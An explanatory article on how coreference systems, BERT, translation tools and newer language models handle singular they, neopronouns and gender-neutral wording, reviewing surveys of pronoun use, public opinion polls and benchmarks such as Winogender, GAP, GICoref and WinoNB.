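# How language models and translation systems handle singular they, neopronouns and gender-neutral language

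## Pronouns, grammatical gender and what the systems are asked to do

English speakers usually refer to one other person as *he* or *she*. Some people go by neither, or by several pronouns. Their options include singular *they* and neopronouns, which are third-person singular pronouns coined as alternatives to *he*, *she* and *they*, such as *xe*, *ze*, *ey* or *thon*. Any program that summarises, writes or translates text about people has to handle these words. Since 2018, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language, have been testing how well programs do this. They also test gender-neutral wording more broadly, such as *firefighter* instead of *fireman*. The programs range from small specialised tools to large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and which power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

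Singular *they* can be generic or personal. Generic singular *they* refers to someone whose identity the speaker does not know or specify, as in *someone left their bag*, and English writers have used it for centuries. Personal singular *they* refers to one known, named person, as in *Riley left their bag*. Institutions took longer to accept the personal use. *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution* (Baumler and Rudinger, 2022) notes that the American Psychological Association began accepting it only in 2019, the year Merriam-Webster added a nonbinary sense of *they* and made it the word of the year.

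Neopronouns are linguistically more unusual because pronouns, unlike nouns and verbs, belong to a closed class of words, which gains members only slowly as ordinary words turn into grammatical ones. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *The SlayQA Benchmark of Social Reasoning*, call neopronouns a unique case because some developed within particular social groups and people invented others deliberately. *Thon* dates from the nineteenth century and *ey* from 1975.

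Using a neopronoun requires learning all its forms, which together are called a pronoun set. The table gives five sets as they appear in the Gender Census (2025), a volunteer's yearly online survey of people who do not fit solely into the category of woman or of man.

| Form | Example | he | she | they | xe | ze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | ___ left early | he | she | they | xe | ze |
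| Object | I called ___ | him | her | them | xem | zir |
| Possessive before a noun | ___ bag is here | his | her | their | xyr | zir |
| Possessive on its own | the bag is ___ | his | hers | theirs | xyrs | zirs |
| Reflexive | Riley blamed ___ | himself | herself | themself | xemself | zirself |

*Her* appears in two rows of the table, as an object and as a possessive, so a researcher building a test has to work out which it is before replacing it with *xem* or *xyr*. Changing the pronoun can also mean changing the verb, because *they* takes a plural verb even for one person (*they are a writer*), while *xe* and *ze* take a singular one. Spelling is not settled, and some people who go by *ze* use *hir* where the table has *zir*.

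### Gender, pronouns and grammar

A person's gender, the pronouns that person uses and the grammatical gender of nouns are separate things, and a program that infers one from another will sometimes be wrong. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2020) takes the relevant distinctions from sociolinguistics. In the paper's terms, social gender covers the roles and traits that a society attaches to people as women or men. Referential gender is what words express about the gender of an actual person, which English does mainly through pronouns. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as with *mother* or *Mrs.*, whether or not the word refers to a particular person. In *every son loves his parents*, there is no particular son, and *his* follows from the word *son* alone. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with.

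A person's legal sex, gender and pronouns do not determine one another. Cao and Daumé give the example of men who perform in drag, some of whom go by *she* on stage and *he* off it. The Common App, an online form for applying to American colleges, has separate questions for legal sex, gender and pronouns. *First-year applicant gender and pronoun trends from 2021–2023* (Kim, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) found that 46.4% of nonbinary applicants (those whose gender is not simply male or female) chose only *they/them*. Another 15.3% chose *he*, *she* and *they*, and 13.4% chose *she* and *they*. Among trans women, 76.1% chose only *she/her* and 14.1% chose *she* and *they*. Even among applicants who gave both their legal sex and their gender as female, 1.7% chose something other than *she/her* alone. Being nonbinary therefore does not imply using *they*, or the reverse.

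Grammatical gender is even less closely tied to the person. The Italian noun *persona* ("person") is feminine even when it refers to a man, and the German *Mädchen* ("girl") is neuter. But for most words that describe people, such as job titles, these languages match the grammatical gender to the person's gender, and other words in the sentence then have to agree.

The English sentence *The new student has arrived* can describe anyone. The usual Italian versions are *Il nuovo studente è arrivato* for a man and *La nuova studentessa è arrivata* for a woman, with a different article, adjective, noun and participle. Written French changes the same four words (*Le nouvel étudiant est arrivé*, *La nouvelle étudiante est arrivée*). German changes only the article and the noun (*Der neue Student ist angekommen*, *Die neue Studentin ist angekommen*). English writers face a choice of gender only when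 they use a pronoun or one of the few nouns and titles with a gender built into their meaning. Turkish and Finnish speakers do not face it even with pronouns, because Turkish *o* and Finnish *hän* each cover both *he* and *she*. The Finnish sentence *Hän saapui* can therefore mean that he arrived or that she did.

This leads to two kinds of error. Misgendering is referring to a person with pronouns or other gendered words that do not match their gender. Gendering is adding a gendered word for a person whose gender the source text does not give, as when a translation program turns *Hän saapui* into *He arrived*. The terms are separate because a gendered guess may be right, in which case the system has gendered the person without misgendering them.

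### Who uses these pronouns, and what other people think of them

There is no good worldwide count. The Common App figures come closest to one for a single large group. About 3.2% of applicants living in the United States in 2023–24 chose something other than only *she/her* or only *he/him*, more than the 2.5% whom Kim and colleagues classed as trans or nonbinary. The applicants are mostly young people heading to college, and the question was optional, so the share among all adults could be quite different.

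Nearly all of that 3.2% is probably *they*. An article in The Conversation on college applicants reported that, of those who went by more than just *she* or just *he*, nearly 97% included *they/them*. Only 19 students used neopronouns alone.

Neopronouns look much more common in surveys that recruit trans and nonbinary people directly. *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* draws on responses from 12,174 trans and nonbinary Americans aged 13 to 24. The Trevor Project, which runs crisis services for LGBTQ young people, recruited them through social media advertisements for its 2024 national survey. Some 15% used only *they/them*, 26% combined *they* with *he* or with *she*, and 17% accepted any pronoun. Another 10% named a pronoun outside the standard options, most often *it* or some version of *xe* or *ze*. People who click on such advertisements are not a random sample,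 but respondents were at least asked about the pronouns they currently use.

The Gender Census used a looser question. It asked people to suppose that everyone accepted all pronouns and found them easy to learn, and then to tick every set they would be happy with. In 2025, 75.0% of the 43,096 respondents ticked *they*, 40.6% *he*, 34.1% *she*, 8.8% *xe* and 5.7% *ze/zir*, and 32.9% chose or wrote in at least one neopronoun. Respondents picked 2.2 sets on average. These are hypothetical preferences from volunteers who heard about the survey online. Three quarters of them were 30 or younger, and just over half were in the United States.

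The survey's design also strongly affects the results. When the organiser moves a pronoun from the write-in box to the list of options, its share typically rises almost ninefold. *Thon* rose about sevenfold this way, to 2.0%. The figures for rare pronouns therefore reflect the form as much as the respondents. The figure for *they* is more stable and has stayed between 74% and 81% every year since 2015.

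The best evidence on the wider public is Pew Research Center's *U.S. teens are less likely than adults to know a trans person*, published in January 2025. Pew recruits mainly through random samples of home addresses, so its results represent the American population. In 2024, 45% of adults said they were comfortable with someone using *they/them* instead of *he* or *she*, and 54% said they were uncomfortable. Among teenagers, 48% were comfortable and 50% were uncomfortable. Adults differed widely by age and party: 61% of those under 30 were comfortable, against 31% of those 65 and over, and two thirds of Democrats were comfortable, while 77% of Republicans were not. Pew's *Gender identity, sexual orientation and the 2024 election* reports that 43% of registered voters were comfortable and 56% were uncomfortable, but it may well rest on some of the same interviews, so it should not count as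 a second confirmation.

Being comfortable with other people's pronouns is not quite the same as being willing to use them. A YouGov (2022) poll came closer to measuring willingness, and half of Americans said they would feel uncomfortable if asked to refer to someone with gender-neutral pronouns. About a quarter knew someone who went by them.

Opinion on pronouns may have shifted since 2024, though a related belief has barely changed. The share of adults who told Pew that sex at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman was 65% in 2024 and 67% in November 2025 (Pew Research Center, *Most Americans are uncomfortable with transgender athletes on sports teams*, 2026). The pronoun polls all concern *they* or gender-neutral pronouns in general. For neopronouns in particular, Bunzeck and Zarrieß cite two studies, from 2021 and 2023, in which people rated them less grammatical than the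 established pronouns.

### The three tasks and how researchers score them

Coreference resolution means deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Search engines and tools that extract facts from documents can use it to work out who did what. Baumler and Rudinger built test sentences for it such as *The paramedics tried to help Riley even though they...*, which ends with either *knew it was too late* or *were already dead*. *They* refers to the paramedics in the first version and Riley in the second, which a reader can tell only by knowing something about emergencies.

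The next task is producing a pronoun, such as filling the blank in *Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr. Aamari went home because ___ felt ill.* The pronouns the input explicitly gives for a person are called that person's stated pronouns, and a model that keeps using them shows pronoun fidelity. Researchers sometimes make the task harder by adding a distractor, a sentence about a second person with different pronouns, to see whether the model mixes the two people up.

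Such a test can be probability-based or generation-based. In a probability-based test, the researcher checks which pronoun from a fixed list (*he*, *she*, *they*, *xe*) the model gives the highest probability in the gap. In a generation-based test, the researcher looks at the pronouns in text the model writes itself. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, since it might rank *xe* above *he* in a gap but avoid pronouns altogether when writing a paragraph. Results also depend on whether the prompt contains a few worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot).

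A translation system has to work out whom a pronoun refers to and then find a suitable form in a language that may not have one. If the source leaves gender open, one solution is gender-neutral translation, which uses neutral wording that the target language already has. In Italian, for example, *il corpo studentesco* ("the student body") avoids choosing between the masculine and feminine words for "students". Some writers go further and replace the gendered ending with a new one, such as the schwa (ə) in Italian.

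When each test item has one right answer, the usual score is accuracy, the share of items that the program gets right. Accuracy can be misleading when a test mixes singular and plural cases. If 100 sentences like the one about Riley are split evenly between the two, a program that always picks the group scores 50% overall but gets every singular *they* wrong. This is why Baumler and Rudinger report singular and plural cases separately.

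Accuracy is a less useful measure for a long text, where a program can both miss references and add false ones. For example, if a story refers to Riley with eight pronouns and a program links five pronouns to Riley, four of them correctly, it has missed four references and added a false one.

- Precision is the share of the program's links that are right: 4 out of 5, or 80%.
- Recall is the share of the true links that the program found: 4 out of 8, or 50%.
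- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 62%.

F1 is below the plain average of 65% because the formula gives more weight to the lower of the two numbers. A program that linked every pronoun in the story to Riley would have perfect recall but poor precision, so it could not get a high F1.

### How well people do

A system's score is hard to interpret without knowing how people handle the same words. In the classic experiments on singular *they*, Foertsch and Gernsbacher (1997) measured reading times. As Baumler and Rudinger summarise the results, generic *they* can be as easy to process as *he* or *she*, or even easier, but singular *they* takes more effort than a gendered pronoun when readers presumably know the person's gender. The second finding is the closest the experiments come to personal *they*. It suggests that if a system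 handles *they* better when it refers to *someone* than when it refers to *Riley*, people share that difficulty to some degree.

Reading *they* more slowly doesn't necessarily mean misreading it. Baumler and Rudinger gave a fluent English speaker a random subset of 100 of their test sentences, in which *they* referred sometimes to a named individual and sometimes to a group, and the reader resolved 96% of the pronouns correctly. There was only one reader, and the sentences were meant to have obvious answers, so 96% is a rough ceiling for this kind of test and not a measure of how people cope with *they* in ordinary prose. The reading times are almost thirty years old, and readers who have grown up with friends who go by *they* may well be quicker now.

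The human baseline for neopronouns is weaker. Bunzeck and Zarrieß write that people can generally use them correctly and productively, but they assume this and did not test it. But in The Trevor Project survey, 62% of the young people who used only *he* or only *she* said that a lot or most of the people they knew respected their pronouns, compared with 38% of those who used anything else. Presumably some of the people around them would not use the right pronouns and others could not get used to them, but the survey does not separate the two groups.

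## 2018 to 2020: coreference tests move beyond he and she

In 2018, researchers testing coreference systems for gender bias focused mainly on stereotypes about women and men. Three groups published tests that year to see whether, for example, a system is less likely to link *she* than *he* to a surgeon. Only one test included *they*.

### Three tests of stereotypes

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced a test called Winogender. Each sentence mentions a person by occupation and a second person, and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. In one example, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger, and the end of the sentence shows which of them the pronoun refers to. Baumler and Rudinger's later sentences about the paramedics and Riley follow the same design. Winogender covers 60 occupations, with two sentence templates for each,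 two versions of the second person (*the passenger* or *someone*) and three pronouns (*he*, *she* and *they*), for a total of 720 sentences.

The pronoun should not affect the answer, and for people it hardly does. Ten crowdworkers judged each of the 720 sentences, and the majority picked the intended person in all but two. Both exceptions were among the 240 sentences containing *they*.

Rudinger and colleagues then ran three systems: one that uses handwritten rules, a statistical one that learns how to weight features of the text, and a neural network. The table shows how often each system linked the pronoun to the occupation. The occupation is the right answer in half of the sentences, so a perfect system would have 50% in every cell.

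| System | *he* | *she* | *they* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | 72% | 29% | 1% |
| Statistical | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural | 87% | 80% | 36% |

Swapping *he* for *she* changed the rule-based system's answer in 68% of sentence pairs and the neural system's in 13%. The errors also followed stereotypes. In the United States, 38.5% of managers were women, but only about 5% of mentions of managers in a large collection of web news were female. None of the three systems ever linked *she* to the manager.

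Where the figures for *they* are low, the systems often linked the word to neither person, rather than to the passenger. Rudinger and colleagues suggest this may be because *they* can also be plural. The statistical system's 50% may not mean perfect accuracy, since the table counts how often a system chose the occupation, whether or not that was correct. The results also provide little evidence about personal singular *they*, because nobody in these sentences has a name. *WinoPron* (2024), which presents a corrected version of the test, criticises the original for treating different grammatical forms of a pronoun as equivalent and for analysing bias only for *he* and *she*.

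Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) built a larger test called WinoBias, described in a separate paper whose main title is also *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. It has 3,160 sentences and 40 occupations but uses only *he* and *she*. Every sentence mentions two occupations. In some sentences, identifying the person the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world, as in *The salesperson sold some books to the librarian because she was trying to sell them*. In others, grammar is enough. In *The nurse called the farmer and thanked her*, *her* cannot refer to the nurse, because English would then require *herself*.

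Zhao and colleagues compared sentences in which the right answer fits employment statistics, such as a female nurse, with sentences in which it goes against them, such as a male nurse. The systems' F1 scores were 21.1 points lower on average on the second kind. One cause was OntoNotes, the mostly news-related text that developers used to train and score these systems. More than 80% of the people it refers to with *he* or *she* are male. Zhao and colleagues added a copy of the training text with the genders swapped and made a few other changes, such as hiding names. These changes cut the strongest system's gap on sentences that need world knowledge from 27.2 points to 2.1.

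*Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) introduced GAP, a test made of 4,454 real passages from Wikipedia. Each passage has a pronoun and two names of the same gender, so gender doesn't reveal which person the pronoun refers to. In a passage about curling, for example, *she* could be Fujisawa or Mari Motohashi. Passages with masculine pronouns outnumbered those with feminine ones nine to one before the researchers balanced them. The best of four existing systems had an F1 of 67.7% on masculine pronouns and 60.0% on feminine ones. Its overall score was 64.0%, below the 66.9% of a simple rule that prefers the name with the same grammatical role as the pronoun.

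### What the tests took for granted

WinoBias and GAP leave out everyone who goes by neither *he* nor *she*. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, lists the binary framing and the fixed set of 40 occupations among WinoBias's limits. Cao and Daumé point out that GAP requires the two names to match in gender, but the paper never defines gender or explains how it was determined. Winogender allows a third value, neutral. Rudinger and colleagues attribute their two or three categories to the limits of the available data.

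Such assumptions were normal at the time. For their 2020 paper, Cao and Daumé randomly sampled 150 papers that mention the word "gender" from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They could tell how 84 of the papers treated social gender, and 78 of those treated it as binary, including two of Daumé's own. Only 3 of the 27 papers that dealt with both social and linguistic gender distinguished between them.

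Of the 150 papers, 22 concerned coreference, and 14 of those studied English and dealt with social gender. Only one of the 14 considered neopronouns or *they* for a specific person. The list of papers in the longer version that Cao and Daumé published in 2021 shows that it was the Winogender paper, which has no neopronouns, so no coreference paper in the sample had tested them.

### Removing the gender cues

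The 2018 tests showed that systems use gender to decide whom a pronoun refers to, but not which words they get the gender from or whether people also use gender this way. Cao and Daumé built a test called MAP (Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun) to find out. Like GAP, it uses Wikipedia passages with one pronoun and two names, and the task is to decide which person the pronoun refers to. The two names in MAP can differ in gender, so a reader can often use gender to choose between them.

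Cao and Daumé then replaced four kinds of cue. One passage begins *Mrs. Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt was the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson*, and with all four replaced it becomes *M. Booth was the younger sibling of T. Schneider*.

| Cue | Original | Replacement | Passages with this cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pronouns | *she* | *they*, *xey* or *ze* | all |
| Names | *Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt* | *M. Booth* | all |
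| Gendered nouns | *sister* | *sibling* | 49% |
| Titles | *Mrs.* | nothing | 3% |

They made several versions of each passage, in two ways:

- Starting from the original, they removed one kind of cue and left the other three in place. The drop in accuracy shows how much that cue matters when the others are available.
- Starting from a version with no cues, they put back *he* and *she*, and then also the names, the gendered nouns or the titles. This shows how much a cue helps with fewer others around.

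A version that keeps only *he* and *she* can still trigger stereotypes. The passage about M. Booth describes T. Schneider as the 36th President of the United States, so a reader who sees *she* will probably rule out Schneider. If the pronoun is *they*, the reader must rely on other information, such as sentence structure.

Crowdworkers judged every version after reading instructions with examples of singular *they* and neopronouns. Their accuracy fell significantly when the pronouns were neutral. Names were the next most important cue. Gendered nouns and titles made no significant difference, though the evidence on titles is weak because only 3% of the passages contain them. Once the pronoun was neutral, removing the other cues had almost no effect. This makes sense, because knowing that Rebekah is usually a woman's name helps only if the pronoun is *he* or *she*.

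Cao and Daumé ran five freely available systems on the same passages: one from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), one from Hugging Face, and three from Stanford (rule-based, statistical and neural). All five were significantly less accurate than the crowdworkers but showed mostly the same pattern, with accuracy falling sharply when the pronouns became neutral. The Stanford rule-based system also did much worse without the names.

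Cao and Daumé conclude that the systems rely heavily on gender to resolve pronouns. That is probably true, but when *xey* replaces *she*, some of the drop could come from the system not recognising *xey* as a pronoun. People could be affected in a similar way, since they may not know *xey* or may read *they* as plural. Cao and Daumé also note that someone who writes *her mother* may be counting on readers to work out from the names who *her* is, and might have repeated a name if the pronoun didn't show gender. They therefore treat the measured effect as an upper bound.

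An example written for the paper gives more direct evidence. It mentions Tom and Mary, then continues *Tom regards herself in the mirror*. Grammar requires *herself* to refer to Tom, but the Hugging Face system and the Stanford rule-based system both linked it to Mary.

### Text by and about trans and nonbinary people

MAP consists of edited sentences about people who went by *he* or *she* in the original. Cao and Daumé put together GICoref (Gender Inclusive Coreference) to include text about people who actually use other pronouns. Its 95 documents are Wikipedia articles about nonbinary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction from Archive of Our Own. Cao and Daumé cut most of the long documents at 1,000 words. Of the pronouns, 27% are forms of *he*, 20% of *she*, 35% of *they* and 18% are neopronouns. Some people in the documents change their name or pronouns partway through,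 and some are misgendered by others.

Cao and Daumé each marked by hand which words refer to the same person. Their annotations agreed with an F1 of 92%. Most differences arose because one of them missed a reference, so the task is not inherently ambiguous for careful readers.

The five systems did far worse. The precision, recall and F1 in the table use a measure called LEA, which calculates the share of links between mentions of each person that a system gets right and gives more weight to people with more mentions. The last three columns show the share of pronouns that the system recognised as referring to something, whether or not it linked them correctly.

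| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | *he*/*she* detected | *they* detected | Neopronouns detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI2 | 40.4% | 29.2% | 33.9% | 96.4% | 93.0% | 25.4% |
| Hugging Face | 68.8% | 22.3% | 33.6% | 95.4% | 85.0% | 21.1% |
| Stanford rule-based | 50.8% | 23.9% | 32.5% | 97.6% | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Stanford statistical | 59.8% | 24.1% | 34.3% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 20.4% |
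| Stanford neural | 59.4% | 24.0% | 34.2% | 96.6% | 90.1% | 0.0% |

On average, the systems detected about 90% of the forms of *they* but only 13% of the neopronouns. The figure for *they* includes plural uses, so it is not evidence that the systems could handle singular *they*. Baumler and Rudinger separated the two uses in 2022 and found that systems did worse on the singular.

A coreference system has to detect the words that refer to something before it can group them, so failing to detect a pronoun is a different error from linking it to the wrong person. If the system does not detect *ze*, it cannot link *ze* to anyone, however clear the context is. One GICoref document contains the words *Soon after Vasold's win was announced, ze spoke with the school newspaper*. The Stanford rule-based system did not detect *ze*. The Hugging Face system detected it but did not link it to Vasold.

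When systems mishandle *they*, the error is usually in linking the pronoun to its antecedent. Another document describes an artwork in which the student Emma Sulkowicz carried a mattress around campus, and mentions that Sulkowicz uses *they/them* pronouns. The Hugging Face system detected *they* but linked it to the artwork.

A system that misses *ze* needs to learn that the word is a pronoun, while one that links *they* to an artwork needs to get better at using context, or at accepting *they* as a pronoun for one person. The table suggests that missed pronouns were not the main reason for the low scores. The detection rates, weighted by how common each pronoun is in GICoref, imply that the systems found about four fifths of all pronouns, but their recall on links was only 22% to 29%. Much of the loss must therefore have come from wrong or missing links, or from trouble with names.

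### Comparing GICoref with news text

Cao and Daumé note that the Stanford neural system had an F1 of 34% on GICoref and 60% on CoNLL-2012, a standard test taken from OntoNotes. Pronouns alone don't explain the 26-point difference, because much of OntoNotes is news, and systems trained on it do worse on other kinds of text even when the pronouns are ordinary.

*OntoGUM* (2021) tested coreference systems on a collection that follows the same annotation rules as OntoNotes but covers 12 other sets of texts, from academic writing to video blogs. Accuracy fell substantially, even on the collection's newswire. According to *Anatomy of OntoGUM* (2021), the Stanford rule-based system's score fell by more than 18 points, or about 30%. But a neural system did relatively well on fiction and other genres with many pronouns, at least when it had information about who was speaking. GICoref contains a good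 deal of fiction, so it is hard to say how much its genres lowered scores.

*Adapting Coreference Resolution for Processing Violent Death Narratives* (Uppunda, Cochran and colleagues, 2021) reports an even larger drop. A neural system trained on OntoNotes scored an F1 of 21.8% on American public-health records of murders and suicides, which are terse and full of jargon, compared with 36.7% on GICoref. After further training on just 20 of these records, it reached 61.4%. A low score on unfamiliar text is therefore weak evidence of a problem with pronouns.

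Comparing pronouns within GICoref is fairer because all the examples come from the same collection. Uppunda and colleagues found that the system's recall was 36.6% for people referred to as *he* or *she* and 24.3% for people referred to with neopronouns. This gap of about 12 points is much smaller than the 26-point gap between GICoref and the standard test. The comparison is still imperfect, since the people with neopronouns may appear in harder documents.

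### Missing from the training data

The most likely reason for the neopronoun gap is that the systems were trained on text that almost never contained these words. In the 2021 version of their paper, Cao and Daumé searched 13 existing coreference collections, including OntoNotes and GAP, for forms of *hir*, *xey* and *ey*. They found no neopronouns, only an apparent typo and some transcripts in which *ey* was short for plural *they*. The examples in the instructions for the people who labelled the collections included *he* 37 times and *she* 9 times, but no neopronouns and no uses of *they* for one specific person.

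Uppunda and colleagues tested this explanation by adding copies of the OntoNotes documents to the training data, with one person's pronouns in each copy replaced by a set such as *zie/zir*. This fairly easy fix raised recall for people with neopronouns from 24.3% to 37.5% and shrank the gap with *he* and *she* from 12 points to 3. Overall F1 on GICoref was still only 42.1%, up from 36.7% without the added copies and compared with 38.4% for Zhao and colleagues' remedy of swapping women and men.

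Many systems also used a table, compiled from web news, of how often each name or noun went with *he*, *she*, *it* or *they*. Cao and Daumé used it to look up people from Wikipedia's list of nonbinary people, using the first name when the full name was missing or rare. For the 41 who go by *they*, the table pointed to *he* or *she* about 71% of the time and to *they* only 5% of the time. It has no column for neopronouns, so a system that relied on it could never get those right.

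All the systems in these tests are older than today's chatbots, so their scores are not a guide to current ones. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, on using people's pronouns and on inferring gender identity from them. The models did notably better than earlier ones on *he*, *she* and *they*, but their accuracy on neopronouns was still inconsistent.

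## 2021 and 2022: singular they in coreference systems and early language models

By 2021, many developers were adapting general models, already trained on a large body of text, to each language task instead of building a separate system for each one. The best known was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learned by filling gaps in sentences, so researchers could easily check which pronouns it predicted. Studies from 2021 and 2022 found that the coreference systems of the time, including some that used BERT, nearly always interpreted *they* as plural when the text mentioned a group it could refer to. BERT hardly recognised neopronouns.

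### Harms that nonbinary people foresaw

Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, surveyed 19 nonbinary people who knew something about AI, mostly researchers, software engineers and students. Sixteen went by *they*, some alongside other pronouns, and one went by *xe*. All but two were white, and 12 lived in the United States. Dev and colleagues ran the survey partly to test its design. The sample is too small and too unusual to infer much about nonbinary people in general from its percentages, so the examples respondents gave are more useful.

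Respondents tried online demonstrations of Google Translate, a coreference system, and a tool that finds the names of people and organisations in text. The survey then asked whether such tools could have undesirable outcomes for nonbinary people, without suggesting any. At least 84% said yes for each tool, and respondents mentioned misgendering for all three. More respondents ranked translation as the most harmful than either of the other two, but only by one or two votes.

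Dev and colleagues distinguished representational harms, such as insulting people or leaving them out, from allocational harms, in which people lose money, services or opportunities. Respondents described both:

- One respondent entered a text about Alice Smith, who plays for a soccer team. The next sentence began *They scored the most goals of any player*, and the coreference system linked *they* to the team.
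- A program that ranks people by how often texts cite them could undercount someone who goes by *xe*.
- A program that scans job applications could reject someone with an unusual chosen name, or a single letter for a first name, because it finds no name.
- A translated medical message with masculine terms could mean that nobody asks a patient about pregnancy before prescribing a drug.

The soccer example is an error that a real system made. The other three are predictions, and the survey does not show how often anything like them happens.

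### Pronouns in Wikipedia and in BERT

Respondents thought such errors occurred partly because training text rarely mentions nonbinary people. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in English Wikipedia, which many models are trained on. In March 2021 it contained *he* more than 15 million times, *they* 4.9 million times and *she* 4.8 million times, but *ze* only 7,400 times, *xe* 4,500 times and *ey* 2,900 times.

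Even these small numbers are much higher than the actual number of neopronouns. *Xe* was mostly the name of an organisation, *ze* was mostly a Polish word, and one example of *ey* came from a passage on Faroese vowels. Many uses of *they* were plural.

The effect was clear in GloVe, an older method that turns each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. In a version trained on Wikipedia, the words closest to *he* included *his* and *man*, while those closest to *xe* included *gtx* and *py*, which have nothing to do with people.

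Dev and colleagues then tested whether BERT would match the pronoun in the previous sentence. A typical item was *Alex went to the hospital for their appointment. ___ was feeling sick.* They used 919 names not strongly associated with women or men, and changed *their* to *his*, *her*, *xir* or *zir*. BERT's top prediction for the gap was the matching pronoun 86.1% of the time for *he*, 78.5% for *she*, 52.1% for *they*, and never for *xe* or *ze*.

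The result for *they* probably understates BERT's accuracy. With *they*, the example becomes *they was feeling sick*, which is not standard English, and 7 of the 20 published templates have a similar problem. The paper does not mention adjusting the verbs. If BERT never chose *they* in those seven and all templates counted equally, its accuracy on the other 13 would be about 80%, roughly the same as for *she*.

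BERT scored zero on *xe* and *ze* for a different reason. It fills a gap with an entry from a fixed vocabulary, which included neither word because BERT splits rare words into pieces, so it had almost no chance of answering correctly.

In a further experiment that avoided the verb problem, Dev and colleagues hid the pronouns in a set of sentences and trained two classifiers on BERT's representation of the context. One learned to tell singular *they* from plural *they*, and the other to tell *he* from plural *they*. On new sentences with plural *they*, the classifier trained with *he* was right 83.3% of the time and the one trained with singular *they* 67.7%. BERT therefore separated the two uses of *they* to some extent, but not as well as it separated *he* from plural *they*.

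### Riley and the paramedics

BERT only had to repeat a pronoun in the hospital sentences. In 2022, Baumler and Rudinger gave coreference systems a harder task, which was to link *they* to a named person when it could also refer to a group. One test sentence was the one about the paramedics who tried to help Riley *even though they were already dead*.

Baumler and Rudinger called the test WinoNB and wrote its sentences by adapting four earlier tests, including Winogender and WinoBias. In each sentence they turned one person into a group and gave the other a name. This often required further changes. For example, several paramedics would not perform CPR on one passenger together, so in the new version they *tried to help*. The researchers filled the resulting 4,077 templates with 15 names: five typical of girls, five typical of boys and five common for both. To test generic *they*, they made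 another set with *someone* in place of the name.

They tested five systems. Cao and Daumé had also tested two of them, the Stanford neural system and the Hugging Face system, which builds on the Stanford one. The third, End-to-End, was also neural, and the last two used BERT and a variant called SpanBERT. The table shows how often each system linked *they* to the right person or group.

| System | Personal singular (*Riley*) | Generic singular (*someone*) | Plural (*the paramedics*) |
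| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-End | 0.8% | 41.6% | 98.4% |
| Stanford neural | 1.0% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Hugging Face | 1.3% | 2.0% | 98.8% |
| BERT | 14.5% | 61.8% | 84.6% |
| SpanBERT | 6.7% | 49.0% | 92.4% |

All five did very badly on personal singular *they*. BERT did best on it but worst on the plural, getting 15.4% of those sentences wrong. A system that ignored the meaning and picked Riley at random in about 15% of sentences would have scored almost the same on both.

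The other systems are no better in this respect. Every system's personal and plural scores average between 48% and 50%, and always choosing the group would give 50%. Some errors were failures to link *they* to either candidate, so BERT may have used the meaning of the sentences slightly, but the scores provide hardly any evidence that it did.

Replacing *Riley* with *someone* helped three of the systems substantially, which fits the longer history of generic *they*. But the paper gives only one plural score per system, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from interpreting the sentence correctly and how much from a general tendency to link *they* to *someone*.

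Including a group as one of the candidates makes a large difference. In another 2022 study, a version of the Hugging Face system resolved *they* correctly in 27.9% of the original Winogender sentences, where both candidates are single people. It got none right in the WinoNB sentences that Baumler and Rudinger adapted from Winogender, where the candidates are *someone* and a group. The earlier tests had therefore made singular *they* look easier for these systems than it was. However, WinoNB cannot test neopronouns, because it depends on a pronoun that can be singular or plural.

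### Was the training text to blame?

Baumler and Rudinger think the main cause was OntoNotes, on which developers had trained or fine-tuned all five systems. They read 100 OntoNotes sentences containing *they* or *them* and found no personal singular uses. In a few cases *they* referred to an institution such as Kraft Foods, and in many others the sentence alone did not show whether the pronoun was singular.

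A sample of 100 cannot rule out rare uses. If 3% of the pronouns were personal singular *they*, a random sample of that size would miss them all about 5% of the time. But Cao and Daumé also searched coreference collections and found no examples of *they* for one specific person in the annotators' instructions, so personal *they* was probably very rare in OntoNotes, if it occurred at all.

It is less certain that this caused the low scores. In support of the idea, Baumler and Rudinger point out that BERT had also learned from books and Wikipedia, which has encouraged singular *they* since at least 2017. But SpanBERT had learned from similar text and scored less than half as well on the personal use. Baumler and Rudinger suggest that SpanBERT, which does better than BERT on OntoNotes, had adapted to that collection and lost some of what it had learned before. This is a guess, and BERT's lead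 is weak evidence for it if BERT was mostly just more likely to pick the individual.

The annotated training text cannot fully explain the generic scores, which range from 1% to 62% among systems that all learned coreference from OntoNotes. The two systems near zero are the Stanford neural system and the Hugging Face system derived from it, so something in their shared design may have kept them from reading "they" as singular.

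The direct test would be to add sentences with personal *they* to the training text and see whether the scores rise. Baumler and Rudinger did not try this, though Uppunda and colleagues had done it for neopronouns and found a clear improvement.

### Newer models and singular they

Today's large language models do much better. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested more than 40 combinations of model and prompt on 174 Reddit comments containing a form of *they*. The models had to label each use as plural, generic singular or specific singular. A 2022 attempt with GPT-3 had been disappointing, but by late 2024 a Claude Sonnet model had precision and recall above 80% on an earlier version of the task.

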